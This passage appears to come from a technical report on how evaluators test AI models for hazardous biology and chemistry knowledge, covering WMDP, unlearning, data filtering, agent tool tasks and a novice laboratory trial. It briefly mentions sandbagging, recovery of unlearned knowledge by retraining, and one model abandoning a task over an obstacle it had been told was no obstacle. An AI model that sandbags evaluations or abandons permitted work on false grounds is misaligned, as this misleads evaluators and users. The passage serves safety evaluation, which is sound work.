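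Desai and colleagues dropped a benchmark as saturated when the gap between the best and the median model was less than 5% of the scale. *Beam Model Technical Report* lists similar scores on WMDP's chemistry questions for three strong models: GLM-5.3 (78.2%), GLM-5.2 (77.5%) and Kimi K3 (77%). Beam scored 62.4%. With about 400 questions, the difference between Beam and the others is well outside the margin of error, but three nearly identical scores don't show how hazardous knowledge changes with general capability. Evaluators would need scores from weaker models to tell whether 62.4% is low for a model with Beam's general capability.

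Measurement error in the general score flattens the fitted line between general and hazardous scores. If only 80% of the variation in measured general scores reflects real differences, a true slope of 0.8 will appear as 0.64. Suppose the average model has a general score of 50 and a hazardous score of 45. A model whose true general capability is 90 should score 77 on the hazardous tasks, but the flattened line predicts about 71, leaving a residual of about 6 points. A model at 20 should score about 5 points below the line. These residuals still reflect general capability, so they overstate the specifically hazardous capability of strong models and understate that of weak ones.

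The particular choice of questions probably causes little of this error. Wang and colleagues found that models' scores on one half of MMLU or GPQA closely matched their scores on the other half, with an estimated reliability of 0.96 or 0.97 for each full test. A bigger concern is that such tests may not cover the general skills that the hazardous task requires. A general score based on knowledge questions could be very precise without measuring whether a model can work through 50 steps with software tools.

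Error in the hazardous score increases the spread of the residuals instead. On a test of 100 items, a score near 45% has a standard error of about 5 points. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 6, chance could account for about 70% of their variance (25 / 36), leaving only about 30% for real differences in risk-specific capability. Evaluators should test M on new hazardous items before relying on its 16-point shortfall.

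The hardest decision is how much biology to include in the general score. Ren and colleagues' capability score includes MedQA and MMLU, so it already measures some medicine and biology. If a model is weak in all of biology, its general score will be lower, and so will the hazardous score predicted from it, which hides part of the weakness. But if the general score includes no biology, a lower-than-expected hazardous score could reflect weak ordinary biology as easily as a lack of hazardous knowledge.

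A good solution is to fit two lines. The first uses only reasoning and coding, and the second adds a separate score for ordinary biology. Suppose the general score in the original example came only from reasoning and coding, and adding biology gives

hazardous = 5 + 0.3 × general + 0.5 × biology

If M scores 70 on both, its expected hazardous score is still 61 and its shortfall 16 points. If it scores 40 in ordinary biology, its expected hazardous score falls to 46 and the shortfall shrinks to 1 point. In that case, M's low hazardous score probably reflects a weakness in biology as a whole.

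The two coefficients, 0.3 and 0.5, are hard to estimate because models with strong reasoning usually have strong biology knowledge too. Evaluators can separate the two effects only if their sample includes models that are much stronger in one than the other. A sample of a dozen models may include just one or two of these, and their scores would largely determine the estimates.

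## Models from which hazardous knowledge was removed

Few released models combine strong reasoning with weak hazardous knowledge, but developers can make one. They can leave hazardous material out of the training data, or retrain a finished model so that it stops answering questions on the subject. Comparing that model with an otherwise identical one is also a good test of the evaluation, because evaluators know roughly what to expect. If developers removed only the hazardous knowledge, scores should fall on hazardous items but not on controls.

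Any other result points to a problem. If both scores fall, the developers removed too much, or the hazardous items mostly measure general capability. If neither falls, the knowledge is still there, or the model can answer the items without it.

### The WMDP questions

Much of this work relies on WMDP, the public question set that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. The biology questions cover topics such as virology, viral genetics, research on enhanced pathogens and the history of biological weapons. The chemistry questions range from the general properties of dangerous materials to their production and use.

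Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so Li and colleagues asked about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is close to it or forms one part of it. Specialists wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The team dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and two more experts reviewed every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. The question set cost more than $200,000.

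Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. But some of the questions are fairly ordinary science. Of the 408 chemistry questions, 127 test general knowledge of the materials. This may be one reason WMDP scores follow general capability so closely.

### Unlearning

Li and colleagues also used WMDP to test unlearning, which means retraining a finished model to remove particular knowledge. Their method, RMU, works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. Training minimises the sum

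L = L_forget + α × L_retain

The first term is small when the activations on hazardous papers are close to a fixed random pattern, which the later parts of the model can't use. The second is small when the activations on ordinary text stay as they were, and α sets the weight of this second term.

As controls, the team used MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The table gives percentages before and after unlearning. Guessing would score 25%.

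| | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
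| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

The biology scores fell by 32 to 45 points, while the overall MMLU score fell by at most 2. This is close to what a sound evaluation should show. Refusal can't explain the fall, because the model's answer is whichever of the four letters it assigns the highest probability.

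The chemistry row is an extra control because Li and colleagues did not apply unlearning to chemistry. They were unsure that the safety benefit would justify the loss of general capability. The chemistry questions have the same format as the biology ones and also concern weapons, yet the chemistry scores barely changed. RMU therefore hadn't simply made the models bad at multiple-choice questions, or at anything to do with weapons.

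Results for the older unlearning methods show why a drop in a hazardous-knowledge score should be checked against a test of general capability. One of these methods, SCRUB, lowered Zephyr's biology score from 63.7% to 43.8%, but it also cut the model's MT-Bench score from 7.33 to 1.43, so the model could hardly hold a conversation. RMU left the MT-Bench score at 7.10.

### Damage to neighbouring subjects

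RMU's side effects appear in the subjects closest to the hazard. College biology scores fell by 5 points in two of the models and by 1 in the third. That test has only 144 questions, so a 5-point fall is about 7 questions and could partly be chance. Virology scores fell by 16 to 35 points, and two of the three models then scored about as well as guessing. Cybersecurity shows the same pattern, with large losses in computer security and small or no losses in computer science.

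Li and colleagues count the model's worse performance on MMLU's virology questions as a fault in the method, because those questions are introductory. They attribute it to the ordinary text used in training, which came from Wikipedia and gave the model little guidance on which biology to keep. They had also collected harmless biology papers for this purpose, but RMU worked better with text unlike the hazardous papers, because similar text could teach the model the same material again.

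An overall average would hide most of this damage. Yi-34B's 35-point loss in virology lowers its MMLU score by only around half a point, because virology is one of 57 subjects. So developers who report only that general capability was unaffected may have removed an entire neighbouring subject. They should report separate scores for general knowledge, ordinary biology and the subjects closest to the hazard, similar to the graded controls described earlier.

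### Filtering the training data

Developers can also prevent a model from learning the material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One model trained on unfiltered text. For another, a strong filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A third model had a weaker filter in the final stage, where a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and discarded only about 5% of the total. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the filtered ones didn't do worse just because they had less training text.

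| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple-choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (text comprehension) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

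Scores on tests of hazardous knowledge fell by 8 to 12 points, while scores on most control tests changed by less than 2. The 7-point rise on LAMBADA probably did not come from filtering, because O'Brien and colleagues elsewhere report 51.9% for the unfiltered model. A 7-point fall on a control test would have been just as hard to interpret.

Both filtered models score 9 or 10 points above guessing in the first hazardous row, but only at about the level of guessing in the second, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The second format is harder, and even the unfiltered model scored only 36%, so a floor effect could be hiding some remaining knowledge.

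But the first format may overstate what the models know. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest option gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, and that three larger models scored 50% to 55% when they saw only the options. The first row of the table leaves out the 405 questions that all three models got right without seeing the questions. The published figures imply that the three would still get 27% to 34% of the remaining 868 right from the options alone. The filtered models' 34% and 35% may therefore come largely from clues in the options.

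Another result suggests that these scores can change without any change in real knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on documents containing deliberately false biology, expecting their scores to fall further, but the scores often rose. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models pick up on clues in the questions.

They also checked whether filtering had removed so many exam-style documents that the models were unfamiliar with the format. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the word list flagged. Both models gained about 2 points on WMDP and the gap between them stayed just under 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format did not cause the gap.

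Anthropic ran a similar experiment on material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to score each document for harmfulness, removed those above a threshold and trained pairs of models with and without the filter. They describe the models only as medium-sized. The WMDP score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they report as a 33% reduction because they measure scores from the level of guessing:

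share kept = (score after − 25%) / (score before − 25%) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 67%

This is a sensible way to compare models with different starting points, but it is imprecise when the starting score is already low. If the published margin of 0.4 points on each score is a standard error, the reduction could plausibly be between 22% and 44%. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

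The most accurate classifier in a trial on artificial documents was a large model that followed written instructions. But when the team added it to the filter as a second step, the trained model's hazardous score unexpectedly rose slightly. Real training documents probably differ from the artificial ones, so developers have to judge a filter by training a model on the filtered data and testing it, not only by how well the filter sorts test documents.

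In both studies, the filter and the test share some material. O'Brien and colleagues drew their word list from a collection that includes papers behind the WMDP questions, and Chen and colleagues made their artificial harmful documents from answers to WMDP questions. Scores on other hazardous questions might therefore fall less. Evidence from unlearning is somewhat reassuring, since Li and colleagues report that an earlier version of their method also removed knowledge covered by a private, more sensitive dataset.

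Commercial developers also filter training data, but outsiders can learn little from these efforts. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data of its open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues note that no developer who mentions such filtering says precisely what it removed or how it tested the effect. Outsiders can't attribute a model's low score on hazardous knowledge to filtering without an otherwise identical, unfiltered model for comparison.

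### Excluding viruses from a genome model

Developers can filter DNA training data by excluding whole groups of organisms by name, whereas filtering text requires a judgment about every document. The Arc Institute and its collaborators trained Evo 2, a model that predicts DNA sequences, without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals and plants).

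Evaluators can test such a model with perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts a sequence. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the DNA letter that actually appears at position i, then over N letters

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model's perplexity on a genetic sequence is 1 if it predicts every letter perfectly and 4 if it treats all four letters as equally likely. The control is the same measurement on sequences that stayed in the training data, such as bacterial genomes. Both tests use the same format and scoring, and the model can't refuse either one. Evo 2's developers reported that it poorly predicted the viruses excluded from its training data.

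High perplexity on the excluded viruses would not by itself prove that the exclusion caused it, because viral genomes might be harder for any model to predict. Viruses that infect bacteria are therefore a better control than bacteria. A twin model trained with the excluded genomes would show whether the exclusion was the cause, as O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model does for text, but training one would create the capability that the developers wanted to avoid.

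### Absent and suppressed knowledge

Unlearning looks much more thorough than filtering when measured by the share of the above-guessing score that a model keeps. RMU left its three models with 11% to 18% of their biology score, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models kept 50% to 58% on the multiple-choice version. But these scores don't show whether the knowledge is absent or only suppressed. A filtered model never learned the material that the filter caught, whereas an unlearned model did, and the retraining may only prevent it from using what it learned.

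Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three of a model's layers. But when they trained a simple classifier to read the right answers from the model's activations, it did only slightly better than guessing. They take this as a sign that the knowledge is not merely hidden, though a better method might still find it.

Researchers have sometimes recovered knowledge that a model seemed to lose through unlearning. A rule-out claim based on suppressed knowledge therefore depends on who can modify the model. As long as the provider keeps the weights secure and controls any retraining, Yi-34B's score of 30.7% after unlearning fairly describes what users can get from it on these questions. If the weights are public or someone might steal them, the claim should rest on the model's score before unlearning, 75.3%.

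A claim that rules out hazardous capability has a firmer basis when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted further training on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. The researchers caution that tests like theirs can only set a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. Filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Like the earlier check on models whose hazardous scores stay flat, this result suggests that the models lack knowledge.

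Models that had undergone circuit breaking, another method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, did badly even when given an abstract containing the answer. Failing with the abstract is thus a sign of suppression, but it doesn't show that the model still has the knowledge, because filtered models with circuit breaking added also failed.

These results limit what a developer can claim about a filtered model. If users can attach documents or the model can search the web, the rule-out claim has to cover the model with those sources, and evaluators should test it with them. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model may add little when the information is easy to find, since people could search for it themselves. That is less reassuring when the material is public but hard to understand, because a person may need the model to explain and combine the sources.

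### Where hazardous biology ends

College biology appears fairly separable from hazardous biology, at least on questions that test facts. Virology is much harder to separate. Li and colleagues used it as a control and counted its loss as damage. O'Brien and colleagues kept only high-school and college biology in their biology control, leaving out virology and medical genetics because these subjects overlap with WMDP. Both choices are defensible, but if a filtered model lost all its virology, Li and colleagues would report a serious side effect, while O'Brien and colleagues would not measure the loss.

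Filters also have difficulty separating hazardous material from harmless material. On labelled documents, O'Brien and colleagues' word list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The proportion is probably lower still in ordinary web text, where hazardous documents are rarer. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filters did the most harm to harmless chemistry and biology. Even Evo 2's clear boundary doesn't separate dangerous viruses from harmless ones, since many viruses that infect plants or animals pose no danger to people, and some are useful in gene therapy.

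Hazardous skills that depend on reasoning may be even harder to separate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and less well for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Planning or troubleshooting a long experiment fits neither category, since it draws on specific facts and on abilities that a model needs for any science, which developers want to keep. O'Brien and colleagues' models were small, had no chat training and answered only multiple-choice questions, so the results can't show how much filtering would reduce a current model's performance on such tasks.

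Before training, developers should decide which subjects a model must still know, which it must not know and which they are willing to let it lose, and they should publish that list with the scores for each subject. Otherwise they could count virology as a control if the model still knows it and as part of the hazard if it doesn't, and the removal would look precise either way.

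## Comparing question sets, agent tasks and laboratory trials

Studies of filtering and unlearning mostly use multiple-choice questions to measure the effect on a model. A lower score suggests that the model has lost facts or can no longer pick them out of a list, but biological work also requires diagnosing problems, using software, planning and manual laboratory work. Different types of test cover different parts of that work, and models often do worse on one type than on another. Evaluators then have to work out whether the difference in scores comes from the hazardous subject matter or the type of test.

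### What each type of test adds

Recall questions, such as those in WMDP, ask for a fact or a short inference from one. Troubleshooting questions describe a procedure that failed and ask why, so the model also needs practical knowledge that textbooks tend to leave out. Two widely used sets go beyond recall in this way. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers general laboratory biology, and SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers practical virology.

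In a tool-use task, the model must choose suitable software, find the right data, run the program and detect errors in the output. In long planning tasks, such as those in *ABC-Bench*, later steps also depend on earlier ones, so an early mistake can ruin the result.

A laboratory trial also involves a person, and the model's advice helps only if that person asks a useful question, recognises a bad answer and can do the work by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report such a trial with 153 novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

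Average accuracy can be a poor measure of risk when a task has many steps. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, point out that a model might fail 75% of a test's questions on practical know-how, while the 25% it gets right together give fairly complete instructions for one task. The average would then understate the risk. It can also overstate the risk, because a model that gets each step of a ten-step plan right 90% of the time, independently, gets the whole plan right only about 35% of the time.

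Ackerman and colleagues list the tasks that an attacker would need to complete and write questions under each one, so that evaluators can report results by task. Their first version covers only bacterial threats. The list includes some tasks that aren't biology, such as keeping a project secret. A model's ability to help with these tasks probably comes mostly from general capability, and evaluators could test it with a harmless project that has to stay confidential.

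### Crossing task type with content

Evaluators need harmless and hazardous versions of each task type to separate the effect of the hazard from the effect of the task type. Existing tests cover some of these combinations.

| Type of task | Harmless content | Hazardous content |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | College biology questions in MMLU | WMDP |
| Troubleshooting | Protocol questions in LAB-Bench | Virology Capabilities Test |
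| Tool use | RAND's task with a fluorescent protein | RAND's task with a viral protein |
| Long planning | Fragment Design in *ABC-Bench* | Screening Evasion in *ABC-Bench* |
| A person's hands | Hong and colleagues' trial | None |

None of these rows is a proper matched pair, and the last cell should stay empty for ethical reasons. But even an incomplete grid helps prevent a common mistake, which an invented example illustrates.

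| | Recall, harmless | Recall, hazardous | Planning, harmless | Planning, hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | 90% | 80% | 45% | 27% |
| Model T | 90% | 80% | 75% | 27% |

Both models score 80% on hazardous recall and 27% on hazardous planning. S's score also halves between recall and planning when the content is harmless, so it is bad at long plans in general, and an ordinary upgrade could fix that. An evaluator who saw only the hazardous scores might conclude that both models know the dangerous facts but lack the specialist skill to use them, which would be wrong for S.

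The log-odds scale from earlier makes the comparison more precise. With L for the log-odds of a score, the extra drop on hazardous planning is

extra drop = [L(planning, harmless) − L(planning, hazardous)] − [L(recall, harmless) − L(recall, hazardous)]

S's performance drops by about 0.8 on hazardous content in both types of task, so the extra drop in planning is roughly zero. T's performance drops by 0.81 in recall and 2.09 in planning, an extra drop of 1.28. T therefore has some difficulty specific to hazardous planning, although the cause could still be refusal or sandbagging.

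The calculation uses four scores, each with its own sampling error. With 100 independent items in each cell, the margin of error on the extra drop is about 1.0, so T's result only just exceeds it. Evaluators also need to count refusals in every cell, because models may refuse open questions more often than multiple-choice ones, as Epifantsev and colleagues found. That difference in refusals alone could create a gap between two types of hazardous task.

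### LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test

LAB-Bench has multiple-choice questions on laboratory protocols, biological sequences, cloning and scientific figures. For its protocol questions, the developers inserted errors into published protocols and asked models to spot them. SecureBio's virology questions concern problems in complex laboratory procedures and often include an image. SecureBio wanted questions whose answers nobody could find on the internet, and expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas.

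The experts' 22.1% is low partly because they had to select every correct statement from a list instead of choosing one answer. With five statements there are 31 possible selections, so a blind guess selects exactly the right ones about 3% of the time, compared with 20% on an ordinary question with five options. SecureBio also offers the questions in single-answer and open formats, and models scored higher in the open format than when selecting every correct statement. A model's score is therefore comparable with the experts' 22.1% only if it comes from the same format. A fair comparison with the much higher 0.55 to 0.59 mentioned earlier for Anthropic's models on a virology test with images also requires the same questions.

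Epoch AI argues in its 2025 analysis *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the virology test is substantially more informative about biological risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP. The virology questions target practical knowledge relevant to producing animal pathogens, while LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general and WMDP resembles a textbook quiz. Epoch AI also doubts that inserted errors resemble the ones people make in real laboratories, and notes that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

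This argument is convincing for the hazardous column of the grid. But a control task needs to require the same general skills rather than resemble an attack, so LAB-Bench's distance from weapons is an advantage there. The bigger problem is that LAB-Bench and the virology test differ in format, difficulty and use of images as well as in hazard. If a model scores 85% on LAB-Bench and 40% on the virology test, any of those differences could explain the gap. A better control would keep the virology test's format and image-based questions but ask about failed procedures with harmless microbes, and the same experts would answer both sets.

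LAB-Bench may also have become too easy to distinguish between strong models. In 2025, Epoch AI already considered LAB-Bench and WMDP largely saturated, but not the virology test.

Epoch AI treats a poor score on such benchmarks as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but considers a high score highly ambiguous. A poor score is reassuring only if evaluators have ruled out refusals, weak elicitation and faulty questions as causes.

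### RAND's tests of agents and biological tools

Lee and colleagues at RAND tested seven models released between February and April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. In the first part of the study, the models had web access and had to name suitable biological software. Thirty-two questions asked which tool performs a given function, such as generating protein structures, with no further context. Another 29 described a design goal that carried some risk. The researchers asked every question in both multiple-choice form, with 53 options, and open-ended form, and ran each version three times.

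On the questions without context, six of the seven models scored above 80% in the multiple-choice format, and all seven did slightly worse with open answers. Guessing can't explain much of that difference, since a random guess among 53 tools would succeed only about 2% of the time if one were correct. The list may help by naming a tool that a model wouldn't have produced unprompted.

Scores fell much more on the design scenarios, with many between about 30% and 70%. Part of the drop came from denials, Lee and colleagues' term for model refusals and filter blocks combined, which were common in the closed-weight models. But models that answered all or nearly all the questions also did noticeably worse on the scenarios, so denials weren't the only cause.

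The rest of the fall may partly reflect a lack of general rather than risk-specific capability, because a scenario also requires the model to turn a goal into a technical requirement before it can choose a tool. Lee and colleagues also warn that they wrote the two sets separately rather than adding context to the first. The sets are small, with 32 questions in one and 29 in the other, so the margin of error on a fall from 80% to 50% is about 23 percentage points. A 30-point fall is therefore probably real, but a 10-point fall might be due to chance.

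Evaluators could separate these causes by writing each question in three versions: the bare function, a scenario with a harmless goal, and the same scenario with a hazardous goal. A drop in performance between the first two would show the effect of adding context, and a drop between the last two would show the effect of making the goal hazardous.

In the second part of the study, agents received the code for a biological tool and tried to complete simple demonstration tasks, with ten attempts at each version. One tool predicts which mutations help a virus avoid antibodies. Agents that attempted the task for this tool could generally complete it, though not on every attempt, and failures often resulted from a single mistake.

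The other tool designs proteins. Its task had two versions, one with a harmless fluorescent protein and one with a viral surface protein. Six automatic checks tested, for example, whether the agent had used the tool's main functions and whether the new protein had an appropriate length. Lee and colleagues did not test whether any of the proteins would work.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 generally did well on the fluorescent protein, but refusals or filters stopped them on the viral protein, so their failures there don't measure ability. For the other models, the viral version was also harder in ways unrelated to danger. Its data were spread over two databases, while the fluorescent protein's were in one, and the most common error was to use only one source of data. The tool also came with a tutorial on the fluorescent protein. A harmless protein with equally scattered data and no tutorial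 would be a closer control.

Other failures had little to do with biology. Grok 4.3 often abandoned the design task when it found that the computer had no graphics processor, even though it had been told that the ordinary processor was enough. Lee and colleagues count this as a genuine failure but think a user could probably correct it with a short clarification. An evaluator interested in biological skill should probably run the task again with clearer instructions and report both results.

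More biological detail in the prompt helped many agents with the fluorescent protein, partly by telling them its expected length, but agents did noticeably worse on the viral protein as the prompts became more detailed. Lee and colleagues suggest that details about the viral protein's structure drew agents away from the database with the complete sequence. An evaluator using a single prompt could have found a large or small gap between the two proteins, depending on which prompt they chose.

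The demonstration tasks were too easy to rank the strongest models. Open-weight models were competitive with closed ones on the fluorescent protein task, but Lee and colleagues caution that harder tasks could reveal a gap in real design ability. The results are also uncertain because a model that succeeds in all ten attempts could have a true success rate as low as about 74%.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

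Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models, but no scientific protocols or help from staff.

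The five tasks were pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and measuring RNA. Together they model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the researchers used a harmless virus and kept the tasks biologically separate. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the providers' safety classifiers. Hong and colleagues chose these models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench's protocol questions.

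The main measure was completion of the core sequence of cell culture, cloning and virus production. Four people with access to models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed it. The table also shows results for each task and for an intermediate milestone in each. Some of the success rates are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

| | Success, internet only | Success, with models | Milestone, internet only | Milestone, with models |
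|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | – | – |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 64.5% | 75.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 18.2% |
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | – | – |

The result for the core sequence is much weaker evidence against uplift than it looks, because almost everyone failed. This floor effect left the trial with little chance of detecting a difference. Even if 10 of the 77 people with models had finished, about twice the internet group's rate, the result would not have been statistically significant. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in success to a more than twofold increase.

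Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculate that, at the rate observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Cell culture was more informative because about half the internet group succeeded, so the success rate had room to rise or fall. The rate was 13.6 percentage points higher in the group with models, though the difference narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% with models and 62.5% without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This comparison is somewhat weaker evidence because it excludes people who dropped out after random assignment.

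To make better use of the sparse results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimate that access to AI models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. Their estimate for the whole core sequence is only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), compared with the factor of about 2.9 that three independent gains of 1.42 would give. The tasks aren't independent, since a person who is good at one is likely to be good at another, and the group with AI models did slightly worse at cloning.

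Easier intermediate steps also help with the floor effect. Suppose a procedure has five steps and novices pass each one 60% of the time, so only 8% finish. If a model raises the pass rate to 70% at every step, 17% will finish. A small trial would still have few finishers in either group, but many people in each group would reach the early steps, so evaluators would have more data on the steps where the model might be helping.

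Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. More people with models than without completed every step except the final step of cloning. For each task, the estimated probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. The steps are not independent tests, since nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones. Still, the pattern suggests that the models helped novices start and make progress, even if few finished.

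An intermediate measure has to capture a step needed to meet the final one. In virus production, 14 people with access to models met the final criterion, but only 10 met the milestone, which measured something different. Evaluators who relied on that milestone alone would have seen no difference between the groups.

A high baseline also limits how large a ratio can be. Since 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, no model could have multiplied that rate by more than about 1.8. Epoch AI found a similar problem in Anthropic's written planning trial for Claude Opus 4, where the internet group scored 25% and the threshold for significant added risk was a fivefold increase. Reaching that threshold would require a score of 125%, which is impossible unless the scale goes above 100%.

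The participants' behaviour may partly explain why models with strong benchmark scores gave them only modest gains. Models often produced incorrect sequences and reagents for cloning, and novices would have had difficulty noticing the errors. People with models requested materials sooner, but obtained the correct ones at about the same rate as the internet group. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because video can show hand movements that are hard to describe in text. Heavier use of the models did not predict success at cell culture, though people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

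Because every task was harmless, the trial can't show that the models lacked risk-specific capability. It measures how much they helped novices with general laboratory work, and better models or more practised users could increase that benefit. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as a worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and the trial excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would be obstacles for a real attacker.

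The harmless trial still allows a rough estimate for the empty cell in the grid. Suppose 60% of novices write an adequate plan for a harmless procedure with a model's help, but only 6% complete it in the laboratory, so about one adequate plan in ten succeeds. If 30% can write an adequate plan for a hazardous procedure of similar difficulty, then at the same ratio about 3% would complete it. This estimate assumes that the physical work is equally hard in both cases, and experts would need to judge whether that is plausible.

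### Separate controls for chemistry

LAB-Bench, the Virology Capabilities Test, RAND's study and Hong and colleagues' trial all concern biology. Their results may not carry over to chemistry, which requires different skills. A biologist may need to keep cells free of contamination or check a DNA sequence, while a chemist may need to plan a series of reactions, identify a compound from its spectrum or work out why a process that worked in a flask fails in a larger vessel.

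Biological and chemical agents also differ in how they cause harm. Some biological agents can multiply and spread after release, whereas the amount of a chemical limits the harm it can do. Production at scale therefore matters more in chemistry, and a test that only asks a model to recognise dangerous compounds would not cover it. Suitable chemistry controls could include planning the synthesis of a harmless dye, diagnosing a failed reaction and scaling up an ordinary industrial process.

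Using a biology control for a hazardous chemistry test can make a general weakness in chemistry look like a weakness specific to hazardous chemistry. Suppose a model scores 80% on ordinary biology, 50% on ordinary chemistry and 45% on hazardous chemistry. Its hazardous chemistry score is 35 points below the biology control but only 5 points below the chemistry control, so most of the weakness is in chemistry generally.

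Real models can differ between the two subjects in this way, as Meta's CWM did on WMDP. Li and colleagues' unlearning of hazardous biology also left chemistry scores almost unchanged. A single "chemical and biological" score would hide both results. Toxins made by living things belong partly to biology and partly to chemistry, so a test on them may need controls from both.

Public evidence on chemistry seems to come mainly from multiple-choice questions. WMDP has only a third as many questions on chemistry as on biology, although most of Jin and colleagues' hazard-specific questions are on chemistry. There is much less evidence from open-ended work, and the three experts in Anthropic's chemical red-teaming of Mythos 5.1 disagreed widely. A chemistry counterpart to Hong and colleagues' trial, with harmless products and several intermediate steps, would help show whether strong written answers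 lead to successful laboratory work.

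## What evaluation reports disclose and how the results bear on decisions

Few outsiders can make the comparisons described so far, because developers keep most hazardous test items private and share helpful-only models with few testers. Most readers therefore have to judge a rule-out claim from the system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. They can tell a weak model from a cautious or badly tested one only if the card includes the right details.

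### The STREAM standard

STREAM, published in August 2025, is a checklist of what developers' reports should disclose about chemical and biological question sets and agent tasks. McCaslin and colleagues refined it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, each worth one point, or half a point if a report meets only the minimum. The information must appear in the developer's own report, so a human baseline published only in a benchmark's original paper earns no credit.

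Several criteria help readers to work out why a model scored badly.

| Item | What the report should give | What readers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version tested and how its ability differs from the released model's | Whether the score applies to the released model |
| Active safeguards | The safeguards switched on, any attempts to get round them and, where relevant, the number of refused items | Refusal |
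| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, sampling method, and token and time limits | Poor elicitation |
| Alternative conditions | Results with other safeguards or tools, or a statement that the developer ran no such tests | Refusal and poor elicitation |
| Baselines | Human scores, the participants' qualifications and any differences from the model's test | How hard the items are |
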